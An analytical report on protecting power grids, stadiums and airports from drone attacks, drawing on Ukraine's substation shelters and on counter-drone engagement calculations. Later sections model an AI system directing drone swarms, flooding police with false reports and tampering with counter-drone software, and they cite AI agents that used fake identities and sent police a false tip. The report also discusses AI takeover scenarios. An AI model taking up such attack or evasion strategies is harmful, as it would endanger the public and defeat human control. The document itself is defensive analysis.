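| Reports of suspicious purchases | Partly | Odd orders, payments and delivery addresses may still stand out |
| Informants | Yes, attackers who talk | Hired helpers may talk, and computer records may show the planning |
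| Blocks in drone software | No | Full effect on drones that have them |
| On-screen warnings | Yes, a pilot who wants to comply | Almost nothing |
| Fleet security | No | Most of its effect, unless the AI deceives staff |

### Ukraine's shelters for its power grid

Ukraine has the most experience limiting damage from drones that get through. After Russia began mass strikes on the grid in October 2022, the government decided to protect the largest transmission substations first. In 2023 it set three levels of protection. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news site Censor.net, describes them in detail.

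| Level | Construction | What it should withstand | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbags and gabions (wire baskets filled with stone or sand) | Fragments and near misses | Complete at all priority energy sites, according to the energy minister |
| 2 | Reinforced concrete around a transformer | Direct drone hits and missile fragments | 235 structures by November 2026 |
| 3 | Much larger permanent structures | Direct hits by some missiles | None complete by October 2025 |

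The Level 1 claim comes from Ukrinform's *Second level of protection for energy facilities underway at over 210 sites*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also counts nets and other barriers as Level 1. According to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, tests show that Levels 1 and 2 each reduce damage from indirect hits by about 50%.

Concrete shelters seem to do much better than that against direct drone hits. The energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament that almost every shelter hit by Shaheds had held, and that some had withstood up to 20 hits (UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*). He is responsible for the programme and so has an interest in its success, but a parliamentary commission that strongly criticised the spending also concluded that the shelters worked. By autumn 2025 it had found only one case in which a missile broke through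 a Level 2 shelter and destroyed the transformer inside.

In November 2026 Shmyhal said that a ballistic missile had struck a site with Level 2 protection only once in six months, according to UA.News' *In the past six months, only one instance of a ballistic attack*. This newer official figure is less informative because it measures how often missiles hit such sites, not how strong the shelters are.

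Level 3 was a costly failure. The state's Restoration Agency signed contracts worth UAH 98 billion for 22 structures, but foreign partners didn't want to finance an untested design. Work stopped when the structures were 10–56% complete. According to its own figures for 2023 and 2025, the agency spent UAH 16 billion (roughly $400 million) on Level 3, but its 2024 figures don't separate the levels. Komersant Ukrainian's *9 billion thrown into the air* reports an estimate by Oleksiy Kucherenko, the opposition MP who chaired the parliamentary commission, that a Level 2 shelter costs about UAH 130 million. At that price, UAH 16 billion would have paid for more than 120 Level 2 shelters.

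### What the auditors found

The price of a Level 2 shelter depended heavily on who ordered it. Ukrenergo, the grid operator, paid an average of up to UAH 120 million (a little under $3 million) to shelter each transformer. Journalists found that the Restoration Agency paid UAH 200 million to UAH 500 million. The commission judged Ukrenergo's prices to be broadly in line with the market and the agency's to be three to four times too high.

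Ukraine's state audit office (Рахункова палата) examined the agency's work in 2023 and 2024. Its report, *Реалізація експериментального проекту із захисту критичної інфраструктури паливно-енергетичного сектору* (2025), found that the shelters against drones were on average less than three-quarters ready and those against missiles less than a quarter ready. It also found inflated prices and volumes of work. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine’s energy facilities is incomplete*, the auditors said the agency had no experience in protecting energy sites.

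During the audit, officials corrected about UAH 30 million in inflated costs and contract prices, less than 0.2% of the UAH 18.7 billion the agency had spent. Such a small correction is hard to reconcile with prices three to four times too high, although the auditors visited only four regions. The full audit is restricted, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditors missed most of the overpricing or the commission exaggerated it. In a follow-up, Рахункова палата's *Доповнення до інформаційного повідомлення* reports that officials had carried out four of the ten monitored recommendations and begun the other six.

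Anti-corruption investigators have also released recordings in which people discuss raising kickbacks on shelters at nuclear plants from 10% to 15%.

In March 2026 the government set aside another UAH 22 billion, mostly for protecting equipment such as transformers at smaller substations, water utilities and railways. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine has classified the prices for the protection of energy facilities* reports that the prices are now secret. Secrecy about locations and designs makes sense in wartime, but secret prices make overcharging harder to catch. Progress has been uneven. *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (Дуніна, 2026) reports that builders in one region had finished none of 26 planned shelters by mid-November.

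### The same money spent on interception, shelters or spares

Shmyhal says a Level 2 shelter costs just under $3 million, about the same as a Patriot missile. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrenergo facilities without protection* (2025) reports Kucherenko's estimate that an unprotected transformer lost to drones was worth about $7 million. At these prices, a spare transformer costs more than twice as much as a shelter or a missile.

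Suppose a utility has seven such transformers, and 14 Shaheds get past the national air defence, two for each transformer. The comparison uses these assumptions:

- A drone that nobody stops hits its target, and a hit destroys an unsheltered transformer half the time.
- A Patriot stops its target 90% of the time, and the utility fires one missile for each transformer.
- A local team with interceptor drones stops 80% of the drones it faces and costs $500,000 a year.
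- A sheltered transformer survives 95% of hits.

| Use of $21 million | What it buys | Transformers lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | Nothing | 5.3 of 7 |
| Patriot missiles | Seven shots | 3.7 |
| Interceptor teams | Seven teams for six years | 1.3 |
| Level 2 shelters | Seven shelters | 0.7 |
| Spare transformers | Three spares | 5.3, with three quickly replaced |

Shelters are clearly better than Patriots because they remain in place for the second drone and the next attack. Their advantage over interceptor teams is less certain, because the two would be equally good if a sheltered transformer survived only 90% of hits. The teams can also protect the rest of the substation and nearby houses, but they would stop fewer jet-powered drones, and they must be paid even in years without an attack.

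The result depends just as much on the price of the shelter. At the top of the Restoration Agency's range, a shelter costs more than $11 million, well above the value of the transformer inside, and the same $21 million would protect only one transformer. The calculation leaves out the cost of blackouts. Including it would strengthen the case for every kind of protection.

### Spares, repairs and backup power

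Spares can save years of waiting, although they look poor in that table because they don't prevent losses. Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order. If a new one took two years to arrive and a spare took two months to install, three spares would save five and a half years of outages. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, says that long manufacturing times and a lack of compatible replacements delayed repairs throughout the war.

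The IEA recommends standardising equipment, so that one spare fits many sites, and keeping skilled repair staff in-house. Ukraine has more than 20,000 specialists working on repairs and has sent out over 8,000 tonnes of equipment from special hubs, which Shmyhal says lets crews restore facilities within days. But EUISS, the EU's foreign-policy research institute, reports that in two years Ukraine restored only about 5 of more than 25 gigawatts of lost generating capacity. UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* cites an estimate that critical-infrastructure sites lack 25–30% of the staff they need.

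A repaired transformer in the open can be hit again. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*, reports that repeat strikes are damaging equipment before crews finish repairing it. Culverwell (2026), in *Reporter's notebook*, reports that workers at one thermal power plant put down their tools and went to the bunkers when the siren sounded. Sheltering protects the workers, who are harder to replace than most equipment, but every alarm delays the repair.

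Backup power reduces the harm while repairs continue. The IEA describes a hospital in Zhytomyr where solar panels and a small battery keep intensive care and surgery running for several hours during blackouts. The energy company DTEK spread a 200-megawatt battery system across six sites. The system cost €125 million and can supply 600,000 homes for two hours. Spreading equipment out also means one hit destroys less of it. Within a substation, distance and fire walls keep one burning transformer from igniting the next. An old site may have no room for this, so engineers should plan the spacing before they build.

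### What hardening can't cover

Even in Ukraine, engineers can protect only part of the power system. The head of the Restoration Agency said that enclosing a large thermal power plant would require a structure like the one at Chernobyl and take about five years. Yaroslav Ponomarenko of Ukrenergo says that most of the equipment that can currently be protected already has protection, but that technical constraints rule out concrete around some substation parts (Новини.LIVE's *Россия усилила атаки на энергетику* (2026)).

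Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, Ukrenergo's former head, argues that a country doesn't need to shelter every transformer. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025) reports his claim that the grid's 160 to 180 large transformers can carry two to three times what Ukraine consumes. The 70 or more already under concrete would therefore meet all or nearly all of the country's demand.

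A year later, that looks too optimistic. On 7 November 2026 President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it consumed, but that strikes on substations and power lines were causing serious shortages, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*. Russia has also begun attacking smaller regional substations. Shelters can protect the transformers that would take longest to replace, but some areas may still lose power.

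In peacetime, the number of small sites is a stronger objection to building shelters. Suppose the United States has 50,000 substations. Two known sabotage attempts in a little over six years would mean a yearly risk of about one in 160,000 for each site. Even if every attempt destroyed a $7 million transformer, the expected loss per site would be less than $50 a year. Building a $3 million shelter at every substation would cost $150 billion. Most owners would do better to share a stock of spares and fit netting or barriers only at the few sites whose loss would cause a long blackout. A country that expects war should assume a much higher risk and start building earlier.

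Hardening works against drones regardless of how they are guided. It doesn't require legal authority to fire at them, so private owners who can afford it can use it without waiting for the police.

Crowds are harder to protect because people move and can't be enclosed in concrete while they watch a match. Organisers can move them under cover, but this takes time. British safety guidance sets a maximum of eight minutes for spectators to leave the stands. At a steady rate, only about a fifth of them would get out in the 100 seconds of warning a stadium might have. Organisers should therefore plan for many people to still be in their seats when a drone arrives, and keep first-aiders and bleeding-control kits close to the stands and a route clear for ambulances.

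An airport can plan its recovery in similar detail. Before an incident, managers should agree who will inspect the runway for debris, who can declare it safe and which flights will leave first. They also need bomb technicians on call, because a crashed drone may still carry a live explosive, as the one at Leipzig/Halle did.

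## How existing defences would fare against an AI-directed attack

A well-defended civilian site would have a good chance against one drone that an AI system flew over a radio link, but very little chance against 20 drones that steered themselves. The drones' guidance and number matter more than whether a person or an AI system planned the attack. Nobody has publicly tested a civilian site against an AI-directed attack, so this section estimates the outcome from the evidence for each step of the defence.

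### One power station, three attacks

The hypothetical site is a gas-fired power station on the edge of an American city. It has radar, cameras, and receivers for radio signals and Remote ID. Netting covers its transformers, and a certified police officer is on duty with approved equipment for jamming drones or taking them over. Few real sites have all of this, so the results are probably too optimistic.

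An AI system might send one small drone controlled over a live radio link. It might instead send 20 small drones that steer by onboard vision, transmit nothing and arrive together. Or it might send a few such drones to each of ten sites in the region while giving police and control rooms false reports. In the table, a step "holds" if it works well enough for the next step to go ahead.

| Step | One drone on a radio link | Twenty autonomous drones | Ten sites at once, with false reports | Evidence |
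|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Holds | Radar and cameras work; radio receivers don't | Holds here, but many sites have no radar | Good |
| Track | Holds | Strained, since one camera can't follow 20 drones | Holds here | Fair |
| Identify | Often uncertain | Easier, since few harmless flights look like this | Slow where staff rely on phone reports | Fair |
| Decide | Holds with an officer on duty | Holds, but with little time | Fails where the decision has to come from elsewhere | Weak |
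| Stop | Usually holds | Fails | Fails | Good |
| Recover | Holds | Depends on netting, shelters and spares | Crews and spares run short | Good, mostly from Ukraine |

An AI pilot would make little difference to the defence against a single drone. If the AI runs in a data centre, it needs a radio link just as a human pilot does, and jamming would cut off either one. But the officer may lose the simplest response, which is to find the pilot nearby and talk to them.

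An attack by 20 drones is easier to identify than an attack by one, because a lone drone near the fence is probably a hobbyist's, while 20 silent drones heading for the same transformers almost certainly are not. The defence fails when the officer tries to stop them. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that the government's list of approved counter-drone equipment has 21 systems from seven vendors, and the permitted technologies it names all work by radio, so switching to another model on the list wouldn't help. The netting might stop several of the drones, but anything without netting or a shelter would be exposed. This is the most certain result in the table, because it follows from how the equipment works.

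Sharing one police team among the ten sites would cost less, but it would also fail against this attack. If all ten sites needed the team at the same hour, it could protect only one.

False reports would slow the police further. Suppose a regional centre has four officers who each need five minutes to check a report, so together they can check 48 an hour. If 60 reports come in each hour, 24 are waiting after two hours, and a genuine report that arrives then has to wait half an hour. AI agents have already used fake identities and sent police a false tip, so an AI directing an attack could plausibly send false reports. However, no public case combines such reports with drones, and an attack on ten sites would need far more hardware and helpers than the other two attacks.

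Gatwick's 30-hour closure suggests that reports of drones can do a lot of damage on their own. The best protection is sensors whose readings the site's own staff can see, so that they don't have to wait for the regional centre. Staff should also confirm any urgent instruction by calling back on a number they already have.

### How many drones a defence can stop

Suppose a federal team with interceptor drones joins the officer at the power station. For a group of drones that arrives together, the number it stops on average is:

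drones stopped = p × n × ⌊(W − D) ÷ t⌋

W is the warning time, D the time needed for a decision, t the time for each engagement, n the number of interceptor crews and p the chance that an engagement succeeds. The brackets mean rounding down, because an unfinished engagement doesn't stop a drone. The formula works as long as engagements don't outnumber drones.

If a crew has 100 seconds of warning and the decision to engage takes 20, it has 80 seconds left to stop the drones. Each engagement takes 15 seconds, so the crew can make five attempts. If 80% of them succeed, it stops four drones in a 20-drone attack and 16 get through.

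| Decision time | Attempts per crew | Stopped by one crew | Stopped by two | Stopped by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 20 seconds | 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 50 seconds | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 80 seconds | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

These inputs are invented, and 80% is optimistic. At Ukraine's rate of roughly one drone destroyed for every four interceptor sorties, one crew with 20 seconds to decide would stop about one drone in 20.

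Adding crews helps little at first and then a great deal. If each decision takes 20 seconds, four crews can make 20 attempts, so they stop all 20 drones only if every attempt succeeds, which happens about 1% of the time. Five crews would stop them all about half the time, and six about 94% of the time. These figures assume that crews know at once which drones they have missed and divide the remaining drones perfectly among themselves. This sharp rise explains why a defence can look excellent against 15 drones and fail against 25.

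It also depends on the attempts being independent, which they often aren't. An 80% success rate could mean that each attempt has an 80% chance against any drone, or that the method always works against 80% of drone types and never against the rest. A test against one drone of each type would give the same score in both cases. Suppose six crews face 20 identical drones. If each attempt has an 80% chance, the crews stop all the drones 94% of the time. If success depends on the drone type, they stop all of them 80% of the time and none of them 20% of the time.

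Real equipment does not fail entirely independently or entirely together, but shared failures are common. For example, a drone missing from one detector's signal library may be missing from several. Adding a second method that works differently therefore helps more than adding another copy of the first. If two methods each fail against 20% of drone types, and they fail independently, only 4% of types defeat both.

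### Letting a machine decide

Pre-delegated engagement, in which a machine jams or fires on conditions set in advance, would remove most of the decision time.

The gain from automatic engagement depends on how long the human decision takes. Cutting it from 20 seconds to two gives one crew a sixth attempt, which stops 0.8 more drones on average, whereas a second crew would stop four more. If the officer has to phone somebody and the decision takes 80 seconds, automating it raises the number of attempts from one to six, but an officer on duty with the authority to act would achieve nearly as much. Automatic engagement matters most when the warning is very short. If buildings hide a drone flying at 20 m/s until it is 500 m away, it arrives 25 seconds after it appears. That leaves time for one attempt if a machine decides in two seconds, but none if a human takes 20.

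The drawback is that the machine would also attack harmless drones. If 1,000 harmless drones intrude on a site each year and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, the machine would attack about 50 a year. If one interception in 200 seriously hurts somebody, each site would see about one serious injury every four years, even if a real attack never came.

A narrower trigger would avoid most of these mistakes. For example, the machine could act only when at least five drones without Remote ID approached the site together at speed. Few hobbyists would set it off, but a badly documented light show or a fleet of delivery drones might, so staff would need a reliable list of planned flights and a quick way to switch off the automatic mode.

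The greater danger is that defences will shoot down crewed aircraft by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, cites these incidents in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He says that warships and air defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, but that forces have seldom used them in combat. A power station near a city also has more uninvolved aircraft around it than a warship at sea.

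Human control does not always prevent mistaken shots either, since people fired the laser at the balloon near El Paso. Automation is easier to justify when it stops a weapon from firing. The Army laser that shut itself down as an airliner neared its line of aim acted faster than an operator could have, and a mistaken shutdown usually means missing one drone.

In 2021 an Army counter-drone official said that Pentagon policy required a human to be involved in the decision to fire. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The policy, Directive 3000.09, bans no type of autonomous weapon, according to War on the Rocks. An earlier version let human-supervised weapons choose targets other than people when defending a manned installation against a saturation attack. The 2023 version exempts supervised defence of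 installations from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, DefenseScoop (2023) reports.

That policy binds only the Defense Department, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out. A 2026 White House memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so a base commander should check the current text.

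American police have no similar freedom, since the July rule appears to prohibit automatic jamming. Department of Homeland Security officers work under separate rules. The department requires human oversight of AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that affect health, safety or critical infrastructure. Its chief AI officer can now waive the department's own AI rules but not the law, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. If those AI rules cover counter-drone software, a waiver could remove one obstacle to automatic engagement, though probably not the main one.

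Most civilian sites would do better to invest in an officer on duty and a second method of stopping drones than in automatic firing. The case for automatic firing is stronger at a remote power plant in a country at war, because few harmless drones fly there and attacks actually happen.

### Tampering with the defence's software

An attacker who can break into computers might not need to saturate the defence. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lists cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the ways such weapons can fail, along with jamming, spoofing and decoys. Civilian equipment has the same weaknesses, and usually fewer people look after it.

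Tampering with the system's software could make it miss real drones or report drones that aren't there. A false track wastes time and might close a runway when a human is in charge, but with automatic engagement it could also make the site's own equipment jam or fire at empty air or a passing aircraft. Automatic engagement therefore makes the software a more valuable target, and an AI attacker that is better at hacking than at handling hardware would have good reason to prefer that target.

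Keeping the system off the internet helps but is not enough. In 2011 a virus infected the systems US crews used to fly Predator and Reaper drones from Creech Air Force Base. Shrestha and colleagues write that it recorded the pilots' keystrokes, spread between separate networks on removable drives, and survived repeated attempts to remove it. The crews were military professionals supported by a dedicated security staff, which a substation doesn't have.

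The small number of suppliers adds to the risk. If the seven approved vendors had equal market shares, one bad update could affect about one in seven protected sites on the same day. The saturation calculation leaves out this shared failure too. The evidence for the danger is indirect, since the 2026 break-ins by AI agents were into ordinary computer systems and no public case involves an AI system tampering with a counter-drone system.

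Site owners can do several things about it:

- Install updates at a few sites first, and wait before installing them at the rest.
- Fly a test drone regularly to check that the system still detects it.
- Keep one simple sensor, such as a separate camera, that shares no software with the main system.
- Fit a hand-operated switch that cuts power to anything that jams or fires.

Faster purchasing could weaken these precautions. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo to speed up the military's purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons. Under the memo, the services won't repeat a safety review of the same system and configuration unless a material change creates a new risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a release in The St. Kitts Nevis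 Observer. Skipping duplicate reviews is reasonable as long as reviewers treat a significant software update as a material change. The memo doesn't change the rules for using the equipment.

### The "Slaughterbots" argument

The best-known public argument over drone defence began in November 2017, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, palm-sized drones use face recognition to find and kill people. Russell wanted to show that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because a few people could launch as many as they liked.

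Scharre replied in the magazine IEEE Spectrum a month later. He called the film "very much science fiction" in his opening, which appears in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) from CNAS, the think tank where he works. He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions about governments, defences and terrorists, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes in full. Events since then have partly supported his view.

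| Assumption that Scharre disputed | The position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction | They build small attack drones by the million, but mostly larger ones, for use against armies |
| No defence against them works | Several defences work, though each fails against some drones |
| Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Anyone can buy a capable drone, but explosives are much harder to get |
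| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Armed groups with state backing, such as the Houthis in Yemen, have done so; no independent cell is known to have |

Scharre's confidence in defences has held up less well than his doubts about terrorists. He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the film's drones, and nets and shelters in Ukraine do protect equipment and roads. But jamming, the main defence against small drones for much of the war, doesn't work against the growing share that are controlled through fibre-optic cable or guided by onboard vision.

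Russell and three co-authors answered Scharre in January 2018, calling unlimited launches by a small group an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" (reposted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018). This is an overstatement, because autonomy removes the need for pilots but not for the slow work of obtaining and moving the aircraft, which took up most of Ukraine's preparations for its attack on the Russian air bases. They were right that militaries would buy small attack drones in quantity. Their example, the Switchblade, was already in mass production, though its 0.6 m wingspan makes it much bigger than anything in the film.

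Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, has restated Russell's case with evidence from Ukraine. He concedes that nets, microwave weapons and other defences can work locally, but argues that they can't cover a whole city, where buildings block the defenders' view and shield drones from microwaves, and where stray shots and debris land on people. Defenders must also install their equipment in advance, which gives an attacker time to study it. The coverage calculations for a large city support him. He is less convincing on supply, because he expects terrorists to get large numbers of armed drones by smuggling or from a sponsor, and an attack with a sponsor's drones would really be a state attack.

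Scharre now expects swarms of cooperating drones to change warfare, probably over several decades. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine's drones were mostly remote-controlled and did not really work together. Onboard guidance has spread since then, but there is still little public evidence of drones cooperating in combat. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver writes in Lawfare that he fears such weapons are coming, and he calls city defence a hard research problem. Because secret military equipment cannot go in every police car, he wants governments to fund many small, open research projects now, so that industry can build the results quickly when cities need them.

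The two sides are partly arguing about different targets. Scharre is closer to the truth about a substation, because its owner can cover it with netting or concrete, but Russell and Choussat are closer to it when the targets are people in the open across a whole city.

### AI takeover and the case for defence

Writers on AI takeover usually treat drones as one tool among many. Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay that once a company has trained an AI system with roughly human abilities, it could run a huge number of copies on its computers, and that together these copies could find some way to defeat people even without being much cleverer than they are. In the darker ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI system kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

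The best reply to Karnofsky is that copying an AI system does not produce more drones. A million copies planning attacks would still have to share whatever aircraft, explosives and helpers they could obtain, and they would run on computers that people can switch off. However, some copies could earn money or break into control systems, so this reply gets weaker as companies connect more machinery to networks.

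In *AI 2027*, the AI system gets the hardware it needs because governments and companies build the robots and factories themselves. They do so because they trust the system and fear falling behind a rival. If that happened, a fence, a jammer and an officer on duty would not help, since the attacker would already control much of the army and industry. Governments would have to act much earlier, when deciding what to connect to the system and who could disconnect it.

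Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks defenders can do better. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for speeding up technologies that help defence more than attack. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he objected that the scenario gives the leading AI system enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. His criticism is fair, and drone defence provides some support for it. In response to drone attacks, Ukraine went from launching almost no interceptor drones to launching thousands a month within about a year.

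Buterin's position has two weak points. Defenders may rely on the same AI systems they need protection from, or on closely related systems that cooperate with one another, as the AI systems in *AI 2027* do. Defences can also improve too late to protect a particular site. Ukraine had time to learn because the attacks came in many waves over years, but a power station hit once by a new type of drone wouldn't have that time.

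### Where an AI attacker would resemble a state

An AI attacker with access to a state's drones would pose much the same problem for a site's defenders as the state itself. The aircraft would have the same speed, range and warhead, so radar, interceptors and concrete would be equally effective against either attacker. The AI might coordinate the drones better and adapt faster between waves, but a transformer under a sound shelter would still survive most hits.

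Deterrence would differ much more. A government that launches drones risks retaliation, and its soldiers and officials can refuse orders or leak plans. An AI system has no territory to strike back at, and the threat of punishment may not deter it. But defenders may be able to cut off the computers it runs on. This wouldn't recall autonomous drones already in the air, but it could prevent the next wave. Emergency planners should therefore know whom to call at the large AI and cloud companies.

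Defenders usually have the advantage of territory. They can run sensors on mains power, learn what normal traffic looks like and build barriers years ahead. They also have more industrial capacity. The United States, for example, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to supply its forces with autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A rogue AI that had to buy drones in small lots through accounts and helpers couldn't match that output. This capacity does less to protect a power station, however, because little of the military's equipment is available to civilian police.

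Defenders can use AI too. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a 2021 test in Utah in which an interceptor called DroneHunter used ground radar data to chase an aeroplane-shaped drone. The manufacturer, Fortem Technologies, ran the test in an empty desert, so it is little evidence of how the interceptor would perform in a city. AI could also sort incoming reports and compare them with sensor tracks, which would help if defenders received a large number of false reports. Used this way, it couldn't bring anything down by mistake.

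An attacker's one lasting advantage in using AI is that it doesn't have to prove its software is safe. Butler and colleagues warn that a learned model can give different outputs for the same input, and that nobody yet has a way to verify the combined behaviour of a large fleet. An attacker can launch anyway and accept the crashes, but a police force has to take these problems seriously before it lets interceptors fly themselves over houses.
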